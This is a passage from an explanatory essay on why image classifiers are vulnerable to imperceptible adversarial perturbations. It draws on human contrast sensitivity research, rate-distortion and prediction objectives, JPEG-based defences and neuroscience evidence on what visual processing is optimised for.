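|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 47 cycles per degree | about 20 |
| Red and green | 44.5 | about 9 |
| Yellow and violet | 26.5 | about 5.5 |

In one model, the median viewer could see detail up to 11 cycles per degree at 20 degrees from the centre of gaze, and a viewer at the 95th percentile up to 17.5. An attack usually changes the red, green and blue values separately, so part of a perturbation may be invisible while the rest can be seen.

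Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, combined 18 sets of measurements into one model and listed other influences. Sensitivity declines with age, mostly because the eye lets less light through and the pupil opens less in the dark, though changes in the nervous system also contribute. Using both eyes helps. If the left eye alone has sensitivity L and the right eye R, the two together have

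√(L² + R²)

so a person with equally good eyes loses about 29% of their sensitivity by closing one.

Domínguez-Vicent, Helghe and colleagues (2021) found in *Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity Function in the Presence of Glare* that glare reduced nine young adults' contrast sensitivity in dim light but made no difference in bright light. Cataract, glaucoma, multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease can also alter contrast sensitivity, according to *Modeling neural contrast sensitivity functions in human visual cortex*. People usually get better at detecting a faint pattern with practice, although the improvement may not carry over to other patterns.

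### One picture at two distances

Many classifiers take pictures 224 pixels wide. Since a cycle needs two pixels, such a picture can carry at most 112 cycles of detail across its width. How fine that detail is for a viewer depends on the angle the picture takes up. A picture of width w at distance d spans

2 · arctan(w / 2d)

Suppose the picture is 10 centimetres wide on the screen. From 57 centimetres away it spans 10 degrees, so its finest detail is 112/10, or about 11 cycles per degree. People with good eyesight can easily see detail this fine if the contrast is high enough. Most of them have a contrast sensitivity well above 7 at 11 cycles per degree, so stripes of 8 steps should be visible to them at this distance.

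From 2.9 metres, the picture spans 2 degrees and its finest detail is 56 cycles per degree. The average limit is 47, but by Ashraf and colleagues' estimates for television viewers, perhaps one person in 20 could resolve this detail, and only at strong contrast. Stripes of 8 steps would be far too faint for them to see.

A perturbation made only of the finest detail is therefore visible from a desk but not from across the room. One with coarser parts would fade more gradually with distance. The classifier has no viewing distance, so it receives the same 50,176 pixels in every case.

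Distance has a smaller effect. The eye focuses less accurately on close objects, which can reduce sensitivity at short range, but Ashraf and colleagues found no consistent trend among their 18 viewers.

### The fine detail that classifiers use

In 2019, Wang and colleagues argued that classifiers respond unexpectedly because they use fine detail that people don't perceive. They separated this detail with a Fourier transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of wave patterns. They built a coarse version from the waves with up to a chosen number of cycles across the picture, and treated the rest as fine detail. They assumed that people perceive only the coarse version, while a network uses both.

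From this they derived a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose a network labels a picture correctly but changes its answer when someone removes the fine detail, while people give both versions the same label. Removing the detail then counts as a successful attack, so the network cannot be both accurate and robust on that picture. The argument holds only if the attacker is allowed a change large enough to remove the detail, and removing all of it may change a picture by more than the usual limit of 8 steps.

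The assumption that people miss fine detail depends on how large the picture appears. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and in the examples that Wang and colleagues show, the fine detail starts at 12 cycles across the picture. If the picture spans 10 degrees, that is 1.2 cycles per degree, within the range where Wuerger and colleagues found people most sensitive. If it appears at its actual size on a sharp tablet held close, it spans about half a degree and the detail starts at about 24 cycles per degree, which is still coarser than the average limit of human vision. People who miss this detail therefore probably do so because it is faint, small on the screen or hidden by stronger patterns. Enlarging the picture only partly helps, because the edges of the enlarged pixels add a distracting pattern.

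Wang and colleagues also found that how much a network uses fine detail depends on its training and design. When trained with correct labels, a network learned coarse structure first. After one pass through the data, it correctly labelled about 40% of the most heavily smoothed training pictures. When trained with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, it did not learn coarse structure first. Blending pairs of pictures during training increased the use of fine detail, while adversarial training mostly reduced it. A ResNet used less fine detail than older designs did.

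These networks were small by current standards, and the later evidence on larger ones is indirect. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) tested large networks trained on broad collections of images. The networks tended to be less sensitive than people to low contrast, and their responses varied irregularly with the fineness of the pattern. They matched people best on masking, where one pattern makes another harder to detect. DINOv2, which learned from images without human labels, came closest to human vision overall. So scale doesn't give every network human-like sensitivity. Being sensitive to a pattern is also different from relying on it to choose a label, since a network could register fine stripes accurately and still classify a cat by its outline.

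### What people sense and how they categorise it

An article in Communications of the ACM says machine-learning models use information that the brain "either does not perceive, or simply ignores". The psychologist Chaz Firestone thinks researchers should treat failing to perceive information and ignoring it as separate explanations. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do in a particular test. Infants drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They may know that objects fall but have poor control of their hands.

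The eye's limits could mislead researchers in the same way. A classifier receives every pixel equally sharply, whereas a person views a photograph on a screen, with eyes that see sharply only at the centre of their gaze. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel value on an ordinary 8-bit display, so they never reach the viewer. When someone fails to respond to such a pattern, we learn nothing about how they would categorise it. Firestone writes that researchers who compare information processing are interested in "processing done by the mind, not the eye".

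He suggests giving machines human limits before comparing them with people. His main example is the eye-like filter that Elsayed and colleagues used to make image alterations that influenced people. But they also attacked ten networks at once and allowed large alterations, so their result doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

A fair test can also confirm a difference between people and networks. Firestone describes networks that failed to learn to tell whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The researchers had ruled out sharpness of vision as the reason. The result is from 2018 and concerns the convolutional networks of that time.

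People may also take in more than they can report. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) tested this with sound. Lepori and Firestone used a program that strips spoken phrases of features a particular speech-recognition system doesn't need. The system still recognizes the phrases, but in earlier tests no listener could write down the words. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments and, instead of asking them to write down the words, had them choose between two answers, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

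| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick the speech clip over the same clip played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the choices shown only after the clip | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

A repeat of the first experiment gave 63.8%. The sums are the most demanding test, because one misheard number usually makes the answer wrong. Catching only "minus" and guessing the smaller answer can't explain the listeners' success, because they scored 67.8% on the trials where that guess would have been wrong.

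These scores show that a listener who can't transcribe a clip may still understand some of it. If listeners either fully understood a clip or purely guessed on each trial, a score of 64.6% would mean they understood it on about 29% of trials. But the clips began as real speech and kept some of its structure. An image perturbation is calculated from a network's output and may contain nothing a person has learned to recognise. Lepori and Firestone accept that some attacks will remain incomprehensible, such as commands in ultrasound, which people can't hear.

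Firestone's distinction is useful, but in practice the eye and the mind are hard to separate. Hou, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Contrast Sensitivity Function* that this function reflects everything from the optics of the eye to neurons in the brain's cortex. Someone may therefore miss a faint pattern even though their eyes sent it to the brain.

People also might not be able to use fine patterns as soon as a sensory limit is removed. Firestone suggests that people might detect some of the regularities in perturbations if they could see them, but a person who has never been able to see a fine pattern has had no chance to learn what it goes with. Researchers would have to train people with feedback to find out whether they could learn to use such patterns.

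### Patterns people see and disregard

People and classifiers also respond differently to changes that people can easily see. In 2017 a team from the University of Michigan put stickers on a stop sign that made a network read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign, although a driver would notice the stickers and still stop.

Firestone concedes that sensory limits may not explain all human insensitivity to attacks, and his earlier work with Zhou supplies examples. Some of the handwritten digits they used had changes to as many as 14% of their pixels, often across prominent parts of the digit. People kept giving the original answer, but they could still have seen the changes, since a person can see stray marks on a 4 and call it a 4. The researchers who made the digits were therefore not justified in concluding from these answers that people could not perceive the changes. Similarly, a visible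 patch in the corner of a photograph gives people no reason to call a daisy a jaguar.

In these cases, people and classifiers rely on different visible patterns to assign the label. Better eyesight would not change the driver's answer. The driver knows that anyone can put a sticker on a sign and that doing so doesn't change the law. That knowledge justifies ignoring the stickers whether or not they help a network predict the label.

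But people also ignore visible patterns because they haven't learned that they matter. A beginner may see a pale bar on a bird's wing and ignore it, while an experienced birdwatcher uses it to identify the species. Both may have equally good eyesight. A standard based on what people ignore would therefore change as they learn.

### Choosing the viewer, the conditions and the aids

Display engineers already have to decide whose vision to design for. According to *Impact of Display Sub-Pixel Arrays on Perceived Gloss and Transparency*, the International Telecommunication Union bases its recommended viewing distance on 30 cycles per degree, the limit for 20/20 vision. That distance is 3.2 screen heights for a Full HD television. Ashraf and colleagues calculate that it would have to be at least 6 screen heights for the resolution to meet the visual limits of 95% of viewers. Wuerger and colleagues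 aimed to describe an average "standard observer". These choices suit different purposes, and none of them sets a single limit for all human vision.

Anyone who makes human vision the standard for features must decide whose vision to use. A standard based on the average viewer would exclude details that only the sharpest-eyed can see, and one based on most people's colour vision would exclude contrasts visible to someone with a fourth kind of colour receptor. The standard must also specify viewing conditions, such as distance, screen brightness and how long the person may look. Vision research doesn't provide a ready-made set. Ashraf and colleagues note in *castleCSF* that even studies that measure contrast sensitivity in similar ways have no agreed test conditions.

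Sometimes the purpose determines which viewer is relevant. If a person checks pictures for tampering before a classifier receives them, the relevant viewer is that person, using the screen and the time they have. There is no such obvious viewer when the question is which patterns belong to a cat.

Aids make the choice harder. Few people would object to glasses, but adaptive optics, which measures and corrects the eye's own optical flaws, is more elaborate. In *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola*, 16 people with this correction had acuity thresholds between 20.6 and 28.5 arcseconds when identifying the orientation of a letter E (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Each pixel of the picture seen from 2.9 metres is about 32 arcseconds wide, so all 16 had sharp enough vision to see detail that most people would miss at that distance.

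Software can go much further, filtering out a photograph's coarse structure, enlarging what remains and multiplying its contrast until anyone can see it. If the standard allows such aids, it excludes almost nothing in an image file for being too hard to see, so whether a feature counts as genuine depends on whether people consider it relevant. If the standard allows no aids, not even glasses, then which features count as genuine depends on how short-sighted the viewer is.

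## What a classifier keeps and what a compressor or predictor discards

The limits of the eye explain why people miss some patterns, but people may also lose patterns that their eyes register. One proposed explanation is that human vision may exist to store a compact version of what a person sees, or to predict what the person will see next, rather than to assign labels. A pattern could indicate the label "cat" very reliably and still contribute so little to either task that vision discards it.

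People usually express this idea informally. The online essay *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* says the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, summarises a scene as objects, whose movements people then predict. It treats illusions as errors in that summary. A commenter objected, much as Wichmann and Geirhos do, that illusions can't produce arbitrary errors. This objection doesn't apply to the proposal about unseen patterns, which concerns what the summary leaves out.

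If the proposal is right, people's failure to notice a pattern is evidence of what human vision is for, not a reason to call the pattern spurious. Whether brains work this way is a biological question, but we can study mathematically whether compression or prediction would lose the patterns a classifier uses. A small example answers much of that mathematical question.

### Three objectives

Training a classifier means lowering its loss. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues give is

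−E[y · (b + Σ w · f(x))]

where the sum runs over the features f, each with its weight w, and b is a constant. A feature lowers this loss only through its correlation with the label. Because Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to the same variance, it makes no difference whether a feature fills half the picture or shifts a few pixels by one step.

A compressor turns a picture x into a string of bits and then rebuilds an approximate picture x̂ from them. Its objective is to

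minimise R subject to E[d(x, x̂)] ≤ D

where R is the average number of bits, d measures the error in the rebuilt picture, and D is the error that someone is willing to accept. A common choice for d is the squared difference between the two pictures. Rate-distortion theory works out the fewest bits that can achieve a given D. The label appears nowhere in the formula.

A predictor stores a summary Z of what it has received so far. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A good summary has a high value of

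I(Z; future) / I(Z; past)

which is the information it keeps about the future for each bit it stores about the past. In practice, one would fix the number of stored bits and maximise the information about the future, because the ratio alone can favour a summary that stores almost nothing. The label is missing here too, although it can return if it helps to predict what comes next.

### Two measurements and one label

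In a sharper version of the earlier example, cats and dogs are equally common, and the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Within each class, the measurement x₁ has mean y and standard deviation 1, while the measurement x₂ has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.02.

The best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives x₁ + 250·x₂. An average cat scores 1 + 25 = 26, and cats' scores have a standard deviation of about 5.1. A cat's score has to fall more than five standard deviations below average for the classifier to call it a dog, which happens about once in six million cases. If an attacker shifts x₂ by 0.2 against the label, the average cat scores 1 − 25 = −24, and the classifier is right only about once in 800,000 cases.

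A compressor has no labels and uses only the spread of the data. Over cats and dogs together, x₁ has a variance of 2 and x₂ a variance of 0.0104. The two are positively correlated because both depend on y, so the compressor first finds the principal axes, the directions along which the data are uncorrelated. The variance is about 2.005 along the long axis, which is nearly parallel to x₁, and 0.0054 along the other.

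If the data along an axis follow a bell curve with variance v, and D is the squared error allowed on that axis, the smallest number of bits is

½ · log₂(v / D) when v is larger than D, and 0 otherwise.

With an allowed error of 0.05 per axis, the compressor needs ½ · log₂(2.005 / 0.05), or about 2.7 bits, for the long axis. It uses no bits for the short axis, because replacing every value there with the average causes an error of only 0.0054. Someone using the stored version can tell cats from dogs with at most about 84% accuracy, the same as with x₁ alone, even though a single bit would be enough to record the classifier's nearly perfect answer.

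In exchange, the compressor is more robust to the attack that ruined the classifier. A shift of 0.2 in x₂ moves a point along the long axis by only about 0.01, which has almost no effect. According to the proposal, people behave in roughly the same way. They miss x₂ and are unaffected when somebody tampers with it.

The calculation treats the data as one bell-shaped cloud, although they form two overlapping ones. A code designed for two clouds would gain just as little from storing x₂, since the penalty for ignoring it completely is at most 0.0104.

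### How the measure of error decides what survives

The result depends heavily on how the compressor measures error and how much error is acceptable. The table compares three settings, assuming that compression errors behave like random noise.

| How errors in x₂ count | Allowed error per axis | Bits for the long axis | Bits for the short axis | Accuracy from the stored version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
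| Same as errors in x₁ | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0 | about 84% |
| Same as errors in x₁ | 0.001 | 5.5 | 1.2 | about 99.6% |
| As if they were 50 times larger | 1 | 2.4 | 0 | about 99.98% |

A stricter limit on error makes the compressor keep x₂, but requires many more bits. Changing how error is measured can preserve x₂ with fewer bits. When errors in x₂ count as if they were 50 times larger, the long axis becomes x₁ + 250·x₂, which is exactly the classifier's formula, so the compressor stores that combination first.

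The factor of 50 makes the spread within each class the same for both measurements. Calculating it requires the labels, but a compressor without them could get close by measuring x₁ and x₂ in units of their overall spread. The long axis alone would then separate about 99% of cats and dogs, before any loss from rounding.

Ilyas and colleagues make the same point about attacks with a Gaussian model, in which vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the data's own. In the example, a shift of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation in x₁ and ten standard deviations in x₂.

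Their theorem gives the extra loss that an attacker can cause when every change has a price C that rises with its size. For measurements that vary independently, it reduces to a sum over the measurements,

Σ [(Cσ² / (Cσ² − 1))² − 1]

where σ² is a measurement's variance within a class, and C must be large enough to keep the attacker's changes finite. With C at 5,000, x₁ contributes 0.0004 to the extra loss and x₂ contributes 3. If the two measurements shared the same total variance equally, the whole sum would be only 0.0016. Ilyas and colleagues prove that an equal spread in every direction always gives the smallest extra loss. The two measures of distance then agree, and the attacker has no cheap direction to exploit.

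Adversarial training in this model replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the classifier treats x₁ as having a variance of 1.19 instead of 1, and x₂ as having 0.107 instead of 0.0004. Its formula becomes roughly x₁ + 1.1·x₂. It is right about 87% of the time, and still about 81% of the time after a shift of 0.2 in x₂. So adversarial training ends up close to the compressor that uses plain squared error. Both give up most of x₂ because they judge it by a distance that ignores how little it varies within a class.

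To claim that people miss x₂ because their vision compresses, we have to say how human vision measures error. Choosing a measure to match what people notice would assume what we set out to explain, because the compressor would then discard whatever people don't notice. The measure has to come from somewhere else, such as the energy that nerve signals use or the harm that a mistake does to an animal.

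### What a predictor would keep

What a predictor should store depends on which measurements persist. Suppose a person watches the same animal for another second and both measurements stay the same. The current x₁ predicts the next x₁, so x₂ helps predict only its own next value. The average squared error is about 0.005 if the predictor stores only x₁ and about 1 if it stores only x₂. Under squared error, a predictor with little storage should therefore drop x₂, as the compressor did. It would keep x₂ if its measure of error gave more weight to small details.

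If x₂ came from something present only at the current moment, such as a reflection that vanishes at once, it wouldn't help predict the next moment under any measure of error. The predictor could therefore discard it, although a classifier with a single photograph could use it.

But if the person will next see a different animal of the same kind, such as another dog from the same pack, the best predictor keeps what the classifier keeps. The new animal has its own random variation, so only the label carries over. One stored bit that records the classifier's answer gives almost a full bit of information about the new animal's measurements, while one that records whether x₁ is positive gives about 0.37 bits.

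Scoring by information also avoids having to choose an error measure, because multiplying x₂ by 50 doesn't change how much information it carries. But someone still has to decide which parts of the future matter. Predicting everything about the next second is a different task from predicting only whether an animal will bite.

I think this makes prediction a weaker explanation than compression for why people miss useful patterns. A predictor often benefits from keeping a pattern that reliably indicates the kind of animal, because the kind of animal affects much of what happens next. Prediction works best as an explanation for patterns that are brief or that add little information to what larger features already show.

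### Reconstruction and classification in real pictures

Real pictures have thousands of measurements instead of two, but they show a similar conflict. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, calculated the principal axes of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They made one version of the pictures from the highest-variance axes, which together explained 90% of the variation in pixel values, and another from the lowest-variance axes, which explained 20%. The two versions shared some axes, since the percentages add up to more than 100%.

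A small network trained on the high-variance version reached 45% accuracy on new pictures filtered in the same way, compared with 55% when it was trained and tested on the low-variance version. A compressor that minimises squared error would keep the high-variance version and discard much of the low-variance one, even though the latter is more useful for labelling.

This is a fairer test of fine detail than the one by Wang and colleagues because its training and test pictures matched. The two experiments also divide pictures differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

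Balestriero and LeCun also trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it. The autoencoders learned the high-variance part first and the low-variance part much later. On ten classes of photographs, networks that rebuilt pictures equally well could differ greatly in how much they retained about the label, with accuracies ranging from 50% to almost 90%. The researchers got the more accurate networks by adding a classification loss during training, which hardly affected the quality of the rebuilt pictures. So a network with plenty of capacity can retain information about the label and still rebuild pictures well, but training it only to rebuild them does little to make it do so.

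When pictures have no background, the axes that are best for rebuilding them are also good for classifying them, even if the compressed code has only a fifth as many numbers as the picture. These axes are less useful for classifying when pictures have backgrounds or higher resolution, or when there are more classes to distinguish. Background accounts for much of the variation in a photograph but often has little to do with the label.

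These results support the mathematical half of the proposal but count against its simplest version as an account of human vision. In natural photographs, broad areas of light and dark produce most of the variation in pixel values, while edges and textures produce much less. People see edges easily and use them to recognise objects. If human vision compressed pictures by minimising squared pixel error, people should be poor at seeing and using edges. Any compression in human vision must therefore use a different measure of error, one that keeps some low-variance patterns and discards others.

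Prediction did somewhat better than plain reconstruction. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking parts of the pictures during training raises the accuracy of autoencoders on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that adding random noise to the pictures and training the network to remove it doesn't bring this benefit. But most forms of masking made results worse on handwritten Arabic digits, where the features useful for reconstruction were already useful for classification.

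Li and colleagues found in 2023 that non-robust features help little in masked image modelling, so masking does not necessarily encourage them. This fits the idea that these features are less useful to a predictor than to a classifier, even when the predictor keeps other information about the label.

### JPEG, a compressor built on human thresholds

The JPEG format for photographs allows a practical test, because its designers used measurements of human vision to decide what to discard. A JPEG program divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. The program then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. If the table has 100 for a fine pattern, a strength of 40 becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0, and the pattern disappears. If the table has 10 instead, the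 same strength becomes 4 and the pattern is kept.

The JPEG standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) describes its example tables as "based on psychovisual thresholding", meaning experiments on when viewers begin to notice a pattern, and adds that the tables may not suit every application. *Feature Distillation* (2018) attributes the design to people being less sensitive to fine patterns than to coarse ones, and proposes a version of JPEG for neural networks.

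JPEG can't explain why people miss fine patterns, because its designers measured what people miss and built those measurements into its quantization table. But we can use it to test whether adversarial examples exploit patterns below the threshold of human vision. If they do, compressing an attacked picture should restore the right label.

JPEG compression looked promising in early tests as a defense against adversarial attacks. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked an ImageNet network that classified 58% of unaltered pictures correctly. An attack that changed pixel values by one step out of 255 reduced accuracy to 23%, and JPEG compression brought it back up to 48%. JPEG helped less against larger attacks, raising accuracy from 11% to 26% at five steps and from 9% to 17% at ten.

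They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help as much. They took the changes that JPEG made to each attacked picture, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the benefit came from the structure of JPEG's changes.

That structure may have little to do with human vision. ImageNet consists of JPEG files, and Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that an attack moves a picture away from the kind the network was trained on, while compression moves it back. If they are right, a format designed without any knowledge of the eye might work just as well, as long as the training pictures had been compressed with it.

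Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG and four other ways of cleaning up attacked pictures against attackers who didn't know about the cleaning. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that an attacker who did know could get past each of the five methods. Rounding makes it hard to calculate a gradient through JPEG, so the attacker compressed the picture as usual but calculated the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. Accuracy with the strongest of the five methods, which was not JPEG, fell to 0%.

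Later tests show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner et al., 2025) used ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, while *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) used all 1,000 classes and stronger attacks. Both compressed pictures with JPEG before a ResNet-50 classified them. The ResNet-50 correctly labelled 100% of the pictures that had not been attacked in the ten-class test and 70.3% in the 1,000-class test.

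| Classes | Budget | Accuracy if the attacker ignores JPEG | Accuracy if the attacker allows for JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4/255 | 99% | 28% |
| 10 | 8/255 | 98% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4/255 | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 8/255 | 60.8% | 0.2% |

An attacker who accounts for JPEG compression can use coarser patterns, which the table preserves, or exploit the rounding. Rounding erases most small changes but greatly enlarges the few that cross a boundary. If the table entry is 100, a strength of 49 rounds to 0, while a strength of 51 rounds to 1 and is decoded as 100.

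The ten-class test used a JPEG quality setting of 25 out of 100, low enough to make pictures look blurry or blocky. Even with this visible loss of detail, the images still contained plenty for an attacker to exploit. This counts against the idea that non-robust features lie only in details too fine or faint for people to see. It doesn't refute the wider proposal, because the network that classified the compressed images still learned from labels alone and could rely on any fragile pattern that survived. A visual system in which every stage served compression might ignore those patterns too.

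*Keep It Real* also tested newer compressors, which are themselves neural networks. Some of them minimise

rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

where λ and β set the importance of each goal, and realism measures how closely the rebuilt pictures as a group resemble natural ones. After compression has removed the exact texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic compressor invents a plausible leaf texture to replace it.

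More realistic compression protected the network better. For one compressor with adjustable realism, the network's accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 16.3% in the less realistic setting and 34.5% in the more realistic one. Much of this protection disappeared when the attacker searched for longer. After 400 steps instead of ten, accuracy fell to 7.7% and 19.2%, and at 8/255 it was only 6.5% in the more realistic setting.

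Such tests can make a compressor look more robust than it is. The compressor Hyperprior seemed almost immune to a direct attack at 4/255, with 78.8% accuracy, but only because its gradients gave the attacker no useful direction. When Räber and colleagues calculated the gradients through a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 1%.

The advantage of realism fits Dziugaite and colleagues' explanation, since a realistic compressor turns a picture back into the kind the classifier was trained on. It gives less support to the idea that discarding information protects a viewer, because the realistic compressors did better by restoring plausible detail. Räber and colleagues also placed a realistic compressor in front of 11 networks that already resisted attacks well, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

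## Evidence from brains and brain models on what vision is optimised for

If human vision works like a compressor or a predictor, it could lose patterns that a classifier needs. To investigate whether it does, neuroscientists usually train a model for one objective on natural pictures and compare its units with recordings from animals or people. If a model trained only to compress pictures develops units that respond like real neurons, compression may have shaped those neurons.

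Many of the recordings come from the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). V1 is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and its neurons respond to simple patterns such as short edges. Many IT neurons respond to complex patterns such as faces.

### Compression in the first stages of vision

In 1961 the physiologist Horace Barlow suggested that the early stages of the senses recode their input to make it less redundant, an idea that became the efficient coding hypothesis. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so if each nerve fibre signalled the brightness of one point, neighbouring fibres would carry mostly the same information. Sending that information with fewer signals would save the animal energy.

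Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave it a concrete form in 1996. Their program described small patches of natural photographs as sums of patterns, and it learned the patterns and their strengths by minimising

Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ · Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared error between the patch I and the sum of the patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by its strength aᵢ. In the second term, the penalty S is lowest when most strengths are near zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The program therefore searched for a set of patterns from which a few could describe each patch. Without using any labels, it found short striped patterns of various sizes and orientations, much like those that excite many V1 neurons.

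Olshausen and Field first filtered the photographs to even out the strength of coarse and fine patterns, which made errors in edges count for more. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that squared error favours broad areas of light and dark over edges. Their code also economises differently from a JPEG file. It keeps few units active, but it can have as many units as the patch has pixels, or more.

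Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2009), in *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*, fitted a model to natural video. The model represented each scene using variables for which simple elements were present and variables for what attributes they had. The presence variables behaved like one well-known type of V1 neuron, and the attribute variables behaved like another.

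### Two kinds of prediction

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a model of the cortex that uses prediction to reduce the signals each area passes on. Each area predicts the activity of the area before it and sends that prediction back, and the earlier area passes on only the errors. Some of the model's units responded much less to a long line than to a short one, as some V1 neurons do. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so the model could predict the long line from its surroundings and had little error to pass on.

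The retina may economise on signals in a similar way. In *A Retinal Circuit Generating a Dynamic Predictive Code for Oriented Features*, Johnston, Seibel and colleagues (2019) found that when retinal cells respond to edges of different orientations, inhibition lets only the start of the response through, which removes redundant information.

Predictive coding in this sense compresses by leaving out what the receiver can already predict. Preparing for the future instead requires keeping whatever helps to predict what comes next. For example, a fly that crosses a frog's view at a steady speed produces few prediction errors, but the frog needs to know the fly's speed to catch it.

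Stephanie Palmer and colleagues looked for this second kind of prediction in 2015 by recording groups of cells in the salamander retina while a bar moved across the animal's view. The cells carried almost as much information about the bar's future as was possible, given how much they carried about its past. Salamanders need this information because their retinas take 50 to 80 milliseconds to process what they receive (Sederberg, MacLean and Palmer, 2017, *Learning to read out predictive information in early visual processing*). A salamander that acted on the latest signal without correcting for the delay would aim at where its prey had been.

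Yoo and Palmer (2016) point out in *Synergy and redundancy of retinal ganglion cells in prediction* that, under efficient coding, we would expect retinal cells to carry very little information about their own future firing. Earlier recordings had shown that they carry a significant amount.

The most direct comparison comes from Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*. They trained a model retina, whose units fire in brief pulses as neurons do, on films of natural scenes. One version had to reconstruct the current frame from its recent activity, while others had to predict a frame a set time ahead. All versions had the same design and penalty for using energy.

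Taylor and colleagues then used each version to predict recordings from the retinas of macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders. In all five sets of recordings, the match improved as the model predicted further ahead, peaked between 56 and 128 milliseconds, and then got worse. When a regular series of dark flashes stops, some real retinal cells fire at about the time the next flash was due. About 16% of the predicting model's units did the same, while the version that reconstructed the present showed no substantial response of this kind.

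This is good evidence for prediction in the retina, but it doesn't rule out compression. Removing the energy penalty made the units' preferred patterns broad and indistinct, so the model's results depended on limiting energy use as well as on prediction. Reconstructing the current frame is only one form of compression, and some earlier compression models better reproduce how retinal cells divide up the visual field.

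The brain could also make prediction easier by changing how it represents a scene. Suppose a bright dot moves across three pixels, one per frame, so the frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If we treat the frames as points in space, the path between them turns by 120 degrees at the middle one. Repeating the last step gives (0, −1, 2), which isn't a possible picture. If we record the dot's position instead, the frames become 1, 2 and 3. The path is straight, and continuing it gives the right answer, 4.

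Olivier Hénaff and colleagues looked for such straightening in people in 2019 by calculating a video's path in perception from how well people could tell its frames apart. Natural video followed a straighter path in perception than in the pixels, while artificial sequences that were straight in the pixels became more curved. *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (Hénaff, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports straightening in recordings from V1 in anaesthetised macaques too. A straighter path helps with prediction, but this doesn't prove that prediction is its purpose, since separating an object's position from its identity would also help with recognition.

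### Networks trained on labels

The evidence that vision is optimised for classification comes mainly from the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared monkey neurons with networks trained to recognise objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their activity. This suggested that object recognition had shaped the later ventral stream.

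Researchers usually measure such a match by showing the same pictures to the animal and the network. For each neuron, they find the weighted sum of the network's units that best reproduces the neuron's responses to some of the pictures. They then use that sum to predict its responses to the rest and correlate the predictions with the recordings. They can also check, without any fitting, whether pictures that produce similar activity in the network also do so in the brain.

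Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) used the second method on 37 models, with data from human and monkey IT. Models that categorised better were more like IT. Many people at the time drew the conclusion in the paper's title, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, where "supervised" means trained on labels.

### Networks trained without labels

That conclusion didn't last, because methods for training without labels improved. In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues reported that networks trained with the best of the newer methods matched neurons in several areas of the monkey's ventral stream about as well as networks trained on labels did. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, found the same with brain scans of people. Their network was trained only to match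 views of the same picture, but it also gave similar outputs for objects of the same category.

Some parts of the ventral stream respond mainly to faces or to places. This selectivity may not require training to recognise those categories, because Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found units selective for faces and for scenes in networks trained without labels. These units shared most of the response preferences that the researchers tested in the corresponding brain regions, such as preferences for curved shapes or for large objects.

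Networks trained on prediction have also done well at explaining activity in later visual areas. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) describes a network trained to predict what the eye will see at its next glimpse of a scene. One version, which started from a network trained without labels, explained more of the variation in human ventral-stream activity than any other network in the comparison.

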